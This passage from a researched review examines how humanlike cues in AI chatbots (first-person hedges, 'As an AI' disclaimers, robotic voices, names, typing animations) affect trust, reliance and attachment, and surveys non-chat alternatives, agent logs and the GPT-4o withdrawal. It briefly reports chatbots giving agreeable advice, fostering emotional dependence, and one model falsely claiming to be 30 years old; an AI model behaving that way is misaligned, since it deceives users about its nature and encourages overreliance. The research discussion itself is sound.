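| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | Not applicable |

First-person hedges significantly reduced people's agreement with the AI and increased their accuracy. Without hedges, the AI had lowered accuracy by about ten points compared with using no AI, and first-person hedges recovered almost nine of those points. An exploratory analysis suggested that accuracy rose because people accepted fewer wrong answers. People did not rate the hedging search engine as significantly more humanlike (3.00 out of 5, compared with 3.07 without hedges).

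"I'm not sure" contains a pronoun and suggests a state of mind, yet it made people less likely to follow bad advice. This is some of the best evidence against treating every humanlike cue as harmful. Participants in the rewriting study may have called such phrases humanlike because the researchers asked them to look for humanlike words. People trying to answer a medical question may hardly notice the phrases.

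But the experiment doesn't show that the "I" was responsible. Impersonal hedges had weaker effects that were not statistically significant, yet the two kinds of hedge did not differ significantly in agreement or accuracy. Within each group, agreement fell more between unhedged and hedged answers with the impersonal hedge (from 84.7% to 70.9%) than with the first-person hedge (from 79.5% to 73.4%). A designer who wants to avoid "I" could reasonably try "It's not clear" and measure the result.

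The hedges seem to have made people more cautious about all the answers, including those without a hedge. In the first-person group, people were about as accurate on answers without a hedge (73.6%) as on answers with one (75.7%). General caution helps when an AI is wrong half the time, as this one was, but it could hurt if the AI were nearly always right. Hedging only the answers that are likely to be wrong should work better, if the system can identify them.

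A company may also be reluctant to use first-person hedges, because people who saw them were less willing to use the system. One participant found it too "non-committal" to trust. Impersonal hedges did not make people less willing to use the system.

### Disclaimers and declarations of love

Adding "As an AI" to a reply also has a drawback. In *COMPANIONSIM*, Anthis, Díaz and Shelby (2026) used a language model to write 2,240 conversations between a user and a chatbot. In most of them, the chatbot was instructed to show a particular companionable behaviour, such as validating the user's feelings, claiming a personal history or calling the user "darling". In others, it either mentioned that it was an AI or dismissed what the user said. In a control version, it had no special behaviour and might answer a question about Spain by saying only that Cádiz is the country's oldest city.

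In the first study, 628 Americans read and rated the conversations. The disclaimer made the chatbot less likeable and lowered "cognitive trust", people's willingness to rely on it for information. Anthis and colleagues do not list a fall in perceived humanlikeness among its effects, which suggests that a disclaimer can have these effects without making a chatbot seem less human.

Surprisingly, companionable behaviour also reduced liking and cognitive trust. In a second study with 3,646 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, India and Nigeria, it lowered both again and made the chatbot seem slightly less humanlike. Claims of a relationship with the user had the largest negative effect. The overall effects were small, and in the first study they were concentrated among women and older people.

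Readers thus preferred a chatbot that neither claimed to love the user nor kept mentioning that it was an AI. This preference fits the retraining experiments, in which people liked a plainer model about as much as the original. It also suggests that a plain answer may work better than a friendly answer with a disclaimer.

These ratings are limited as evidence about attachment because they came from people reading someone else's conversation. Being called "darling" by a chatbot may seem absurd to an onlooker but welcome to someone who has talked to it for months. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* describes mixed results from real conversations. One chatbot's disclosures about itself encouraged users to share deeper thoughts over time, while another's deep, reciprocal disclosures failed to create intimacy. Lower trust could be an improvement if people had trusted the chatbot too much, but these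 ratings can't show whether they had, because the raters never had to use its answers.

### Robotic voices

People on the telephone may not know whether they are talking to a machine, a problem that text mostly doesn't raise. Willison (2018) quotes the writer Stewart Brand, who thought that "the synthetic voice of synthetic intelligence should sound synthetic". *AIs and Robots Should Sound Robotic* (Schneier on Security, 2025), by the security specialist Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan, proposes that every talking AI pass its voice through a ring modulator, the device that gave the Daleks in *Doctor Who* their voices.

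A ring modulator multiplies a voice by a steady tone. A tone of 30 hertz (Hz), for example, splits a 200 Hz component of the voice into two, at 170 and 230 Hz. The frequencies in a human voice are normally multiples of one basic frequency. After this shift they no longer are, and the voice sounds metallic. Schneier and Raghavan suggest a tone between 30 and 80 Hz and an effect strength of at least 20%. Claude wrote the 50-line program they used to produce their samples.

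The proposal has some advantages over a spoken label. Listeners can hear the effect in a one-second clip, in any language, and it doesn't limit what the AI can say. It might also change listeners' automatic social responses. If those responses depend on how realistically a partner behaves, changing the sound could affect them even though changing what listeners believe does not. This is only a hypothesis, since Schneier and Raghavan report no test on listeners.

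They do claim that the effect leaves speech intelligible and that everyone hears it as robotic. Several readers who listened to the samples disagreed. Some thought the samples sounded like a bad telephone line, one found them painful through headphones, and one with poor hearing could barely understand the stronger version. These are only a few blog comments, but the effect clearly needs testing with people who have hearing loss. One reader suggested a flatter, less expressive voice instead, which would be easier to listen to for long periods.

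Readers also objected that criminals would ignore the rule. Schneier and Raghavan agree, but they expect most AI speech to come from large companies that could comply. If honest companies all used robotic voices, though, people might assume that any natural voice belonged to a person, which would help a fraudster with a cloned voice. The rule's benefit would depend on how many people learned not to assume this.

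Another reason to avoid humanlike voices, according to the speech researcher Roger Moore, is that they can raise people's expectations of what a device can do. *A 'Canny' Approach to Spoken Language Interfaces* (2019) also cites work by Wilson and Moore on what robot, alien and cartoon voices could teach designers of talking systems. On this view, a machine's voice should match its abilities. The argument has become harder to apply to current AI, which can often do what a humanlike voice would lead people to expect.

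In the best test of whether voice affects harm, a four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, people who used an engaging voice did not differ significantly in loneliness or dependence from people who used a neutral voice or text. This gives little reason to expect a large effect from changing the voice. However, neither voice was robotic, so the trial can't rule out an effect from a much stranger one. For now, the main reason to use robotic voices is to prevent deception about who is speaking.

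### Names, pictures and typing animations

Bhat and Long propose similar changes for the screen. After examining six chatbots, they suggest replacing names such as "Claude" with titles such as "Language Model Assistant", marking the window "AI-generated text", and letting users switch off typing animations. They would also add an icon beside emotional statements to explain that the system produces them without any inner state or understanding.

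Unless they are worded carefully, some of these changes could replace one false impression with another. One suggested notice reads, "Responses are generated instantly but shown slowly to feel more conversational." Language models produce text piece by piece, so the notice would be false for a product that shows each piece as it arrives. Another would tell users that a sentence came from patterns in emotional support forums, but developers usually can't trace a sentence to particular training texts. The icon's message would also assert that the system has no inner state, which Suleyman and Anthropic disagree about.

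The proposals rest on weaker evidence than the experiments on hedging, because one researcher examined the chatbots, using ten prompts for each, and the pair did not test their designs on users. They do report that an earlier study by Bhat found that simulated typing changed how competent, empathetic and trustworthy a system seemed, even though the system worked no better. The evidence on names and pictures is less encouraging, since a name and a photograph did little to make the chatbot seem humanlike in the financial-advice experiment by Reani and colleagues, and did not change trust.

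Appearance may affect liking more than trust. Zhou and colleagues found that people liked agents less than human partners when the two looked different (g = −0.54), but not significantly less when they looked alike (g = −0.06). A neutral icon might therefore make a chatbot slightly less appealing. None of these studies shows whether it would make users less dependent on the chatbot.

The table sets out what researchers have measured for each change.

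| Change | Effect on perception or trust | Effect on harm or influence |
|---|---|---|
| AI label | Nearly everyone already knew | No detectable protection from agreeable advice |
| Disclosure of persuasive intent | Nearly everyone already knew it was an AI | Less persuasion |
| Repeated reminders | Disputed | Disputed, with arguments but no trial |
| First-person hedges | No significant change in humanlikeness | Fewer wrong answers |
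| "As an AI" in replies | Less liking and cognitive trust | Not measured |
| No personal name or photograph | Little change in humanlikeness, none in trust | Not measured |
| Neutral voice instead of an engaging one | Not compared here | No significant change in loneliness or dependence |
| Ring-modulated voice | Not tested | Not tested |

Most of these experiments changed one kind of cue and left the others in place, so they may not show the benefit of a more thorough change. Cheng and colleagues give the example "I totally get it! How does it make you feel?" Removing the impression of a sympathetic listener takes three edits, to the pronoun, the claim of empathy and the question. An experiment that removed only the "I" might find no effect because the message would still seem to come from someone who cared.

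## What can replace the chat window?

Some interfaces let people point, read or compare instead of chatting. This removes the conversational partner, whereas changing a chatbot's wording or voice does not. In several studies people worked faster with such an interface or preferred it to chatbot text, and participants in one small study stopped writing to the model as if it were a person. But researchers have mostly measured speed and preference, and have hardly tested whether these designs reduce overreliance or emotional dependence.

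### The debate between Shneiderman and Maes

In 1982 Shneiderman coined the term "direct manipulation" for interfaces in which users act on visible objects and controls, for example by dragging a file into a folder. The objects stay on the screen, and users point instead of typing commands. They see the result of each action immediately and can undo it.

Fifteen years later he debated Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab, who built software agents that acted on a user's behalf. In the transcript, published as *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997), Shneiderman demonstrated FilmFinder, which displayed 1,500 films as dots arranged by year and popularity. Users moved sliders to remove films that were too long or of the wrong kind, and titles appeared once fewer than 25 films were left. A similar display of 4,700 young offenders' cases contained lines of dots that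 looked like a bug but turned out to be drug arrests from a single day in one county. Shneiderman doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate every pattern that the eye picks up in a tenth of a second.

Maes's agents learned what a user liked, took the initiative and kept running while the user did something else. One could ask $12 for a second-hand CD, hold out for a high price for most of two months and accept no less than $9. Maes argued that people would have to delegate to agents because the web was too disorganised to display, most new users had no training, and everyone had too much to keep track of. She said she wouldn't want to fix a car's engine herself even if the car had a perfect interface for it.

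Maes and Shneiderman made their clearest predictions in their written statements in *Intelligent Software Agents vs. User-Controlled Direct Manipulation* (Maes, Shneiderman and Miller, 1997). Maes expected direct manipulation to "give way to some form of delegation", and thought almost anyone would have the kind of support staff that only a privileged few then had. Shneiderman expected visual tools to keep improving, because people want to feel in control and take credit for what they do. In the debate, he added that natural language interfaces had not succeeded and that the humanlike or "social" interface would not be the future of computing.

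He was wrong about conversation. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude had billions of monthly users between them by late 2025. Maes was closer to the truth about delegation, but she didn't foresee that it would come through chat. She told the audience that most agents did not use natural language at all. Direct manipulation has also survived, and people still operate their phones mostly by touching things on a screen.

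The two also agreed on more than the title of their debate suggests. Maes said that the most successful agents so far were "pretty much invisible", with no character on the screen, and that agents also needed good visual interfaces. Shneiderman had no objection to clever algorithms underneath an interface as long as the interface stayed predictable, just as a driver can press the pedal without thinking about the engine's adjustments. They disagreed about how much people should do for themselves, which is a separate question from whether the computer should seem human, since an agent doesn't need a persona to recommend films or sell a CD.

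### One task in six interfaces

Suppose a doctor offers a patient with a painful knee a choice of physiotherapy, injections or an operation. In a chat window, the patient would describe the problem and get one reply, probably with a recommendation and an offer to explain more. The table shows how the patient might compare the treatments without a chatbot.

| Interface | What the patient would do |
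|---|---|
| Search-like page | Type the question once and read a summary of each treatment, with a link to the source of each claim |
| Controls on a document | Open the hospital's leaflet, select the section on side effects and press "simplify", which changes only that section |
| Display added to the patient's own view | Read the leaflet as usual, while the software adds recovery times in the margin and underlines outdated claims |
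| Interface generated for the task | Open a web page made for this question and move sliders for pain, cost and time off work to reorder the treatments |
| Several answers side by side | Read ten answers to the same question and see where they disagree |
| Specialised tool | Fill in a form with age, symptoms and scan results, and get estimated outcomes for each treatment |

A language model could power any of these, and none needs an "I", an apology or a personality. But they can still mislead the patient. For example, a search-like page protects people from errors only if they check the sources, and the Pew Research Center's figures on AI summaries suggest that few do.

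The added display changes what people notice while they continue to do the task themselves. A pilot's head-up display, for example, projects speed and altitude onto the view ahead, and a spellchecker underlines possible errors in red. In 1997, Maes suggested something similar, an agent that would learn a user's taste and highlight promising areas of FilmFinder. With this design, people have nobody to confide in or defer to, but they may still lose skills. The AI tool that may have eroded doctors' skills at the Polish colonoscopy clinics was a display of this kind.

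### Editing by pointing

In *DirectGPT*, Masson, Malacria and colleagues (2023) tested a program with controls that act on a document. A user revising a story could select "a White Rabbit" and type "add description of its tail", and only the selected words would change. Instructions the user had already typed, such as "synonym", became buttons they could use on other words. Users could also drag part of a picture into an instruction instead of describing it. The program turned each action into a longer prompt that specified exactly which part the model should change.

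Twelve people edited text, code and simple pictures with both DirectGPT and a copy of ChatGPT, each using GPT-3.5 Turbo. A task took 56 seconds on average with DirectGPT and almost two minutes with chat. With DirectGPT, people needed about half as many prompts, and these averaged 6 words instead of 20. They reached the three-minute limit in 8% of tasks with DirectGPT and 35% with chat. They also rated their DirectGPT results as closer to the target, except on code, where they found it easy to say in words which part they meant.

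With the chat interface, eight of the twelve participants wrote to the model as they would to a person. They said please and thank you, encouraged it, or complained gently, as in "Awesome. You forgot the hands though." With DirectGPT the same people dropped this style, although the tasks were similar. One said that it felt "more like a tool" and not like an assistant to converse with. This is the most interesting result for separability, because people may respond less socially to a model when the interface stops resembling a conversation, even though they know in both cases that they are using a machine.

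However, the study had only twelve participants and was designed to measure efficiency. Masson and colleagues noticed the difference in manners while reading the prompts. The tasks also favoured pointing, since three quarters of them involved changing a particular part of the document. When people had to change all of it, such as by putting a story into the future tense, they typed an ordinary prompt in both interfaces. The old model also often misunderstood descriptions, for instance by deleting a smiley face's eyes along with its nose. A current model would probably make fewer of these mistakes, which would reduce chat's disadvantage in speed.

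DirectGPT might also help people catch errors, because it highlights what has changed. One participant said that with chat it was "basically impossible" to check that the model had changed only what it was supposed to. The study did not count the errors people missed, so it is unclear whether they missed fewer with DirectGPT. It also provides no evidence about emotional dependence, because few people are likely to grow attached to a program during tasks like renaming a variable.

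### Interfaces made for one question

Models can now write the interface as well as the answer. *Generative UI* (Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that responds to any prompt with a complete web page. When asked to explain fractals, it produced a page where people could build the shapes step by step with sliders. *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system built at Stanford University. A model writes down what the user needs, plans the screens and how each part should respond to a click, and then writes the code. The model scores the result and revises it up to five times.

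Both teams asked people which version they preferred. The table leaves out ties.

| Comparison | Preferred the generated interface | Preferred the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Google's system or formatted chatbot text | 82.8% | 13.9% |
| Google's system or the top search result | 90% | 6.7% |
| Google's system or a page made by a human expert | 35.3% | 50.0% |
| Stanford's system or text from Claude 3.7 | 84% | 12% |
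| Stanford's system or text from GPT-4o | 69% | 30% |
| Stanford's system or chat, on people's own questions | 50.8% | 41.1% |

The last row is the best guide to everyday use because participants brought their own questions. Claude wrote the 100 questions for the other two Stanford comparisons, and half of them called for something interactive, such as a chart of a company's sales. For the last comparison, 76 people each supplied five questions they would normally ask a chatbot, on topics including travel plans, shopping and personal matters. The generated interface's lead fell to about ten percentage points. This lead is less certain than 380 comparisons would suggest, because each person contributed five of them. About three in ten people chose the generated interface at least 80% of the time, and almost two in ten chose chat that often.

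Google's figures also make its system look better than it would in use, because raters saw pages finished in advance, whereas a real user would wait a minute or two. The Stanford system could take several minutes. Google's raters compared a page with a single text reply, so the result shows that people prefer pictures and controls to a block of text, not that they dislike conversation.

Neither team tested whether people learned more from the generated pages or made better decisions, and there is some reason to worry about overreliance. When people in the Stanford study commented on credibility or professionalism, 86.5% of them favoured the generated interface, often calling it more authoritative, although many people said both versions answered the question reasonably well. Only about 3% of all comments dealt with credibility, so this is only a hint. But a neat layout, like a confident tone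 of voice, may earn trust without making the answer more accurate. The patient with the painful knee might trust a slider more than a chatty recommendation. Chen, Zhang and colleagues warn that their system's polish could make people overconfident in false information.

### Ten answers at once

Language models generate text with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers, but a chatbot's single reply hides this. Showing several replies together might make the variation visible. It might also make the system seem less like a person, since people don't write several replies at once.

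Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, tested the idea with 19 people at their university. Each person considered one question, such as who invented the light bulb or how to keep a healthy work-life balance. They saw three displays, in an order that varied between people: one GPT-4 answer, ten answers, and ten answers with similar sentences marked in matching colours. After each display, they filled in questionnaires about trust, mental effort and how humanlike the system seemed.

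The number of answers had no significant effect on any of these. With 19 participants, the study could easily have missed a real effect, and most were computing students, who already tended not to see machines as human. The researchers also told participants to imagine that they had asked the question on ten separate occasions, which may have weakened the impression of a machine producing all the answers at once.

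Another explanation, which the interviews suggest, is that people drew opposite conclusions from the same display. One person who saw conflicting answers to a logic puzzle decided that the model "has no idea what it's talking about". Another found the varied answers "very lifelike", and a third pointed out that a human asked the same thing ten times would also vary the reply. One participant took the differences as a sign of wide knowledge. If some people see randomness as mechanical and others as human, the average may not change.

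Agreement between the answers could be more dangerous than disagreement. Several people treated it as confirmation, and one said they wouldn't even check Google if the main answer never changed. Swoopes and colleagues wonder what would happen if a model gave the wrong answer more often than the right one, and their own puzzle is an example. The task is to work out which of three girls has an elder brother, and one clue is that Keira is the oldest child in her family. Seven of the ten answers printed in the paper begin by stating that Keira has an elder brother, so someone who went with the majority would have been wrong.

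However, So and colleagues cite a study of second opinions by Lu, Wang and Yin as evidence that extra answers can reduce overreliance. A second opinion from a different model or source would presumably be more useful than ten from the same one, since a model's answers are likely to share the same mistakes.

### Metaphors other than a person

So and colleagues propose replacing the messaging-app metaphor. They arrange the alternatives along a spectrum, with "anti-anthropomorphism" at one end. Designs of this kind show users how the system works. A chatbot might appear as a fire or a generator and show how much energy each reply uses. It might appear as a data centre and, like the existing research tool TalkTuner, show what the model has inferred about the user. During the pause before a reply, an animation could explain what the model is doing.

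At the other end, designers using "hyper-anthropomorphism" exaggerate humanlike cues until they become uncomfortable. One existing example is Eyecam, a webcam inside a silicone eye that blinks and looks around. So and colleagues also imagine a chatbot in the form of a company employee who claps loudly after everything the user types, to show how hollow a chatbot's praise is. The idea comes from the playwright Bertolt Brecht, who wanted audiences to think about a play rather than lose themselves in it.

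Some objects fall between these and give the model a body without making it a person. A boombox picks music to suit the way its user dances. A mechanical parrot sits on the user's shoulder to remind them that the model imitates language.

These metaphors are a proposal, which So and colleagues call a "design provocation". The researchers leave it to future studies to measure whether any of the metaphors makes people rely less on a chatbot. They accept that the designs would make chatbots harder to use, but argue that some friction is worthwhile, particularly when a conversation is leading someone towards harm.

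The machinery end looks more promising. Showing people what a model has inferred about them might help in the same way as disclosing that a chatbot intends to persuade them. An energy meter would show them the environmental impact, but it wouldn't help the patient judge whether an answer about knee surgery is correct. The uncanny end is riskier, because a design meant to disturb people would reach them when they are already distressed. It also works only if users stay disturbed, and they may get used to it.

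### Specialised tools instead of one chatbot

Ghosh and colleagues make the broadest case against the chat window. They argue that companies have put too much of AI into one kind of product, and they want many separate tools, each with a defined job. Their examples include AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and FourCastNet, which forecasts the weather, neither of which is a chatbot.

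Part of the argument is that a chatbot hides disagreement between sources that a search engine would list, because it chooses among them and presents the result as the answer. Users can challenge that answer, but the friendly question at the end of the reply steers them towards the next topic. People using a specialised tool still have to define their problem, decide what to enter and interpret the output, so they keep practising those skills.

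Limiting what a product does may prevent attachment more reliably than giving it a colder manner would. In the month-long British trial, people came to rely more on a chatbot when they discussed personal topics with it, whatever its manner. Someone who opens a chatbot for help with homework can start talking about loneliness in the same window, whereas a form that compares knee treatments leaves no room for personal conversation.

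Ghosh and colleagues rate five kinds of AI system on nine kinds of harm in a table, where only general-purpose chatbots built on language models have a strong link to all nine. For specialised AI, they rate relationship harms and loss of control as largely not applicable, and skill loss and false information as partly applicable. These ratings are the researchers' judgments, not measurements. Several of the harms, such as pollution from data centres and the concentration of economic power, also have more to do with the size of the industry than with the chat window, since a company could run an equally large data centre to generate web pages.

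Ghosh and colleagues' evidence that repeated use of chatbots erodes people's abilities is weaker than it looks. One of the studies they cite is the colonoscopy study, which did not involve a chatbot. Specialists used its tool for one job within an existing procedure, which is very nearly what Ghosh and colleagues recommend. If the tool did cause the decline in skill, specialised tools can erode skills too.

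Ghosh and colleagues do not want to abolish chatbots, but they object to making conversation the default for everything. They acknowledge that it can help people with certain disabilities, language learners and people who struggle with ordinary computer interfaces. They also mention alternatives that some companies selling chatbots have already begun to offer, including Anthropic's Claude Design, in which users edit a generated design directly, and Google's NotebookLM, which works from documents the user uploads and cites them in its answers.

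### What conversation does well

Conversation suits people who don't yet know what they want. The patient with the painful knee may have only a worry that they can't afford time off work, not three treatments to compare. Someone has to decide in advance what a form will ask, whereas a chatbot can start from the patient's worry and ask about the rest. With a collection of specialised tools, the patient would also have to find the right one.

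Typing a sentence also requires no training, unlike using a complex visual interface. Maes warned in 1997 that designers could not just keep adding sliders and buttons when users had no computer training, although she proposed delegating tasks to agents rather than holding a conversation. One participant in the Stanford study preferred chat because most people already know it, and called the generated interface "a somewhat complex and unfamiliar app".

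Access matters more than familiarity. At the 1997 debate, an audience member asked how Shneiderman would turn his diagrams into speech for a blind person. Shneiderman called the concern legitimate, but replied that blind people are often good at spatial tasks and can find their way around a layout if they can move left, right, forward and back. That may be true of a stable layout that someone has learned, but people can't learn a layout that a model generates anew for each question. Chen, Zhang and colleagues also warn that generated interfaces could create barriers for people who depend on assistive technology. Plain text avoids much of this problem because software can read it aloud.

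Shneiderman argued that speaking a command to a computer uses short-term memory that people need for solving problems, while pointing leaves more of it free. He expected speech to be useful mainly to disabled people and to those whose hands or eyes are busy.

Most of these advantages come from language and do not require a conversational partner. DirectGPT kept a box for typed instructions, and Google's system accepts any prompt that a chatbot would, but neither has to reply as a person. Language can also be combined with pointing. Masson and colleagues describe Put-That-There, a 1980s system that let people say a command while pointing at the object they meant, and later experiments in which people preferred combining the two. Follow-up questions, such as when a chatbot asks how long a patient's knee has hurt, are harder to replace. An interface could show the question as a field to fill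 in, but a patient with an unusual problem might need a field that nobody had thought of, and a model would then have to write it during the exchange. The form would then work somewhat like a conversation, but it would not need humanlike phrases such as "happy to help".

### Agents that work alone

Agents built on language models have brought back delegation, and some can work for hours without help. People supervise them partly by approving their plans, reading logs of their actions, and accepting or rejecting their changes. An agent working for the patient might spend an hour reading trials of the three treatments and return a table of results.

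This kind of supervision removes many of the cues that suggest feelings, because there are fewer turns in which to express sympathy or enthusiasm, and a list of changes can be written without either. But it may strengthen the impression of agency, because a system that works unattended seems more independent than one that only answers questions. The persona could then change from friend to employee. Maes's own comparisons were with a travel agent and a car mechanic, and in 1994 she wrote that an agent could act as a "personal assistant", according to a collection of early predictions kept by Elon University.

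Maes's early agents sometimes had faces. Elon University's collection describes simple cartoon characters that showed when an agent was "thinking" or "working", or didn't have enough information. By 1997 Maes considered such characters unnecessary, and a modern agent doesn't need them either. An entry in its log could read "I wasn't convinced by this trial, so I left it out" or "Excluded: no comparison group". The second is less humanlike, and it is more useful because it gives the reason.

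An agent with a plain log might therefore create less attachment than a chatbot without reducing overreliance. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming linked taking ChatGPT's advice to believing that it can know and reason, not to believing that it can feel. If agents seem more capable and less emotional, people might stop confiding in them but approve their work too readily. This is only an inference. Testing it would require an experiment that gave people the same agent with a chat window and with a log.

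Shneiderman's main worry about agents was that calling software intelligent and autonomous encouraged people to blame the computer for the mistakes of its programmers and operators. He wanted the designers of agents to show users what was happening so that they could supervise it, and he complained that the organisers of a conference on agents had refused to include that topic. Maes agreed that users must be able to understand an agent and take back control. Neither thought this would be easy. Shneiderman said that in control rooms and cockpits, people who aren't sure what an automatic system will do tend to switch it off in an emergency, even when it could have helped.

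An accident during one of Shneiderman and Maes's debates showed how automation can fail its users even without a persona. Maes had suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a sort of agent. A colleague was photographing them with that camera as they spoke, and almost every picture came out blurred. The camera focused on whatever was in a narrow area at the centre of the frame, which happened to be a poster behind the speakers, and the photographer didn't know this. Shneiderman took part of the blame for not explaining it, and thought the manufacturer might deserve some too, because the design didn't show what the camera was doing.

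## What do people lose when the humanlike manner goes?

Removing a chatbot's humanlike manner takes away some of people's enjoyment and their feeling that it understands them, and those already attached to it may feel they have lost a friend. It is much less clear that they would lose any lasting benefit to their health or learning, because although chatbots have helped people in trials, the trials seldom show whether the humanlike manner contributed.

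### Tuning the manner to the purpose

Defenders of humanlike design don't want every AI to sound like a friend. Xiao and colleagues argue that designers should adjust humanlike cues to the system's purpose, the stakes of the conversation and the user's culture, and that the cues shouldn't suggest abilities the system lacks. The word "maybe", for instance, sounds polite to Americans but evasive to Koreans. The table gives their examples.

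| Kind of cue | Where it helps | Where designers should use less of it |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of reasoning or empathy | Mental health support | Search engines, where it could mislead people into trusting results |
| Conversational language | Education | Finance, where transactions are serious |
| Social behaviour | Social chatbots that build rapport | Legal chatbots, where it could suggest false authority |
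| Appearance | A friendly avatar for children's learning | Government services, which need an official identity |

On this view, a tenant whose landlord kept the deposit should get a plain answer, while a child learning to read might do better with a cartoon owl.

Xiao and colleagues did not test their theory on users. Some of the evidence they cite shows that "I" and emotional language make a system seem more credible, which helps people only if the system deserves to be believed. They also warn that humanlike cues raise expectations, so a single failure can make people angrier.

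Mental health is a difficult example. *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care*, a review of the field, describes the concern that patients will believe a chatbot cares for them and feel disillusioned when they learn otherwise. Some people don't want the empathy. In *Voice Assistants for Mental Health Services*, older adults and caregivers found emotional expressions unnatural in a device they thought of as an object.

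Peter, Riemer and West (2025), in *The benefits and dangers of anthropomorphic conversational agents*, argue that language models now often write more persuasively and empathetically than people do, though the models have no true empathy. Their essay for general readers, *Evidence shows AI systems are already too much like humans* (2025), describes how chatbots can help people by explaining legal or medical information at a level each reader understands, or by teaching through questions as a Socratic tutor. They expect calls to stop anthropomorphising such systems to "fall flat", because the systems do communicate as people do.

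Most of these benefits, though, come from what the software can do rather than from its humanlike manner. Software could rewrite a health leaflet for a twelve-year-old without a personality. The tutor is a harder case because questioning a student is a kind of conversation, but an exercise page could also choose each question based on the student's last answer.

### Therapy, loneliness and tutoring

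The review *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* cites evidence that therapy chatbots can reduce symptoms of depression and anxiety in the short term, including a randomised trial of one called Woebot. It also cites a meta-analysis that found overall mental health benefits from AI agents, although results and study quality varied widely.

A therapy chatbot typically combines useful exercises, constant availability and a friendly character. A trial that compares it with no treatment tests all of these together. Comparing it with a booklet is better, but still doesn't separate the effect of the character from the effect of conversation. To isolate the character's effect, researchers would have to give everyone the same exercises, available at the same hours, from either a friendly or a plain system.

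The month-long British trial by Kirk and colleagues came close to this design, although its participants were not patients. Warmth briefly lifted their mood but did not measurably change their emotional health, which suggests that the humanlike manner gives comfort but has little lasting effect.

But a treatment works only if people keep using it, and someone who is depressed might abandon a dry program after two days. This is probably the best argument for a friendly therapy chatbot. The argument is weaker if the friendliness soon loses its appeal, and in the British trial most of its extra appeal had faded within four weeks.

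The same review reports that companion chatbots reduced loneliness in some experiments, and that feeling heard explained part of the reduction. *Tool or Companion?* describes the reductions in loneliness as short-term, but also cites reports of emotional dependence and worsening symptoms. In Guingrich and Graziano's small trial, using Replika had no detectable social benefit over playing word games.

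If feeling heard is what helps, a plain system might still provide some of what sympathy does by answering fully and promptly. People also felt better understood when an AI gave long, prompt answers, in the contest with expert debaters, and when it agreed with them, in the study by Ibrahim and colleagues.

Some of the closeness people feel also depends on a false belief. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports two randomised studies with 492 people, in which partners answered increasingly personal questions by text. In emotionally engaging conversations, people felt closer to the AI than to human partners, but only when the researchers labelled the AI as human. A company that tells users they are talking to an AI therefore loses this advantage even if its chatbot keeps a humanlike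 manner.

The case for humanlike tutors rests mainly on plausible suggestions. A fair test would give some students a humanlike tutor and others a plain exercise page, with the same questions, hints and corrections, then examine both groups weeks later without help. The later, unaided exam matters because students can do well with a tutor present but learn little, as happened when people discussed misinformation with an AI.

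### Why surveys and rated answers disagree

In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, 76% of people said they would prefer a chatbot more humanlike than the one they had just used. But Cheng and colleagues applied their HumT score to large sets of rated answers and found that people on average preferred less humanlike text. Both findings can be right, because the first study asked people what kind of chatbot they would prefer, while the second looked at how people rated answers.

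The survey did not define "humanlike". People tended to judge it by how the conversation went, whereas HumT measures only tone. Someone who wants a chatbot to follow the conversation better, but dislikes "happy to help", would favour more humanlike AI in the survey and less humanlike text in the ratings. Comments from people who compared replies fit this explanation. Those who chose the plainer replies called them "less wordy" and "more to the point".

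People were also judging from different starting points. The chatbot in the survey was instructed not to claim a body or emotions, so "more humanlike" meant more humanlike than a fairly restrained chatbot. Some of the rejected replies in the rated sets were much more humanlike than that. One model, asked its age, claimed to be 30, and the user preferred another model's reply that it was an AI. Many people may want a manner somewhere between that restraint and claiming to be human.

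The topic of conversation probably explains part of the difference. The survey followed a few minutes of small talk, and greetings were the only exchanges where raters leaned towards the more humanlike reply. But in one of the larger sets, people preferred the plainer reply on every topic, including life advice and creative writing. Culture may also matter, since the wish for more humanlike AI was stronger in countries culturally further from the United States, while HumT relies on a model of mostly American English.

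The numbers conflict less than they appear to, because they measure different things. The survey's 76% is a share of people, while the largest gap in the rated answers was a 4% difference in how humanlike the text seemed. Tone therefore had only a small influence on which answer people chose. Neither study measured what people wanted after a month of use.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

Users protested when OpenAI took away GPT-4o, whose manner they had grown used to. OpenAI launched the model on 13 May 2024 and replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. It was ChatGPT's default for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). The protesters used the hashtag #Keep4o, as *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) describes. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". A Japanese user quoted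 in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) wrote, "I cried all morning."

OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days, then removed it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 after about two weeks' notice. OpenAI (2026) explained that some customers had needed more time to move their work and had preferred the model's "conversational style and warmth". The company had since given its newer models more personality, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Fortune (2026) estimated that this could be about 100,000 people. The percentage may understate the model's appeal, since people who didn't pay could not choose it.

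Lai analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed a personal attachment to the model, and 13% described depending on it for work. Wu collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages over eight months and classified the reasons people gave for keeping the model, with up to two reasons per post.

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
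| Trust, emotional support or an ongoing relationship | 37% |
| Its style of conversation and the quality of its replies | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Wider public or ethical concerns | 25% |
| Personalised help and a history of working together | 11% |

The posts are good evidence that some people were distressed, but they can't show how common the distress was. Lai's came from only 381 accounts, and Wu's from 6,270 accounts that posted almost ten times each on average. Wu's percentages are also approximate, because an AI model sorted the posts.

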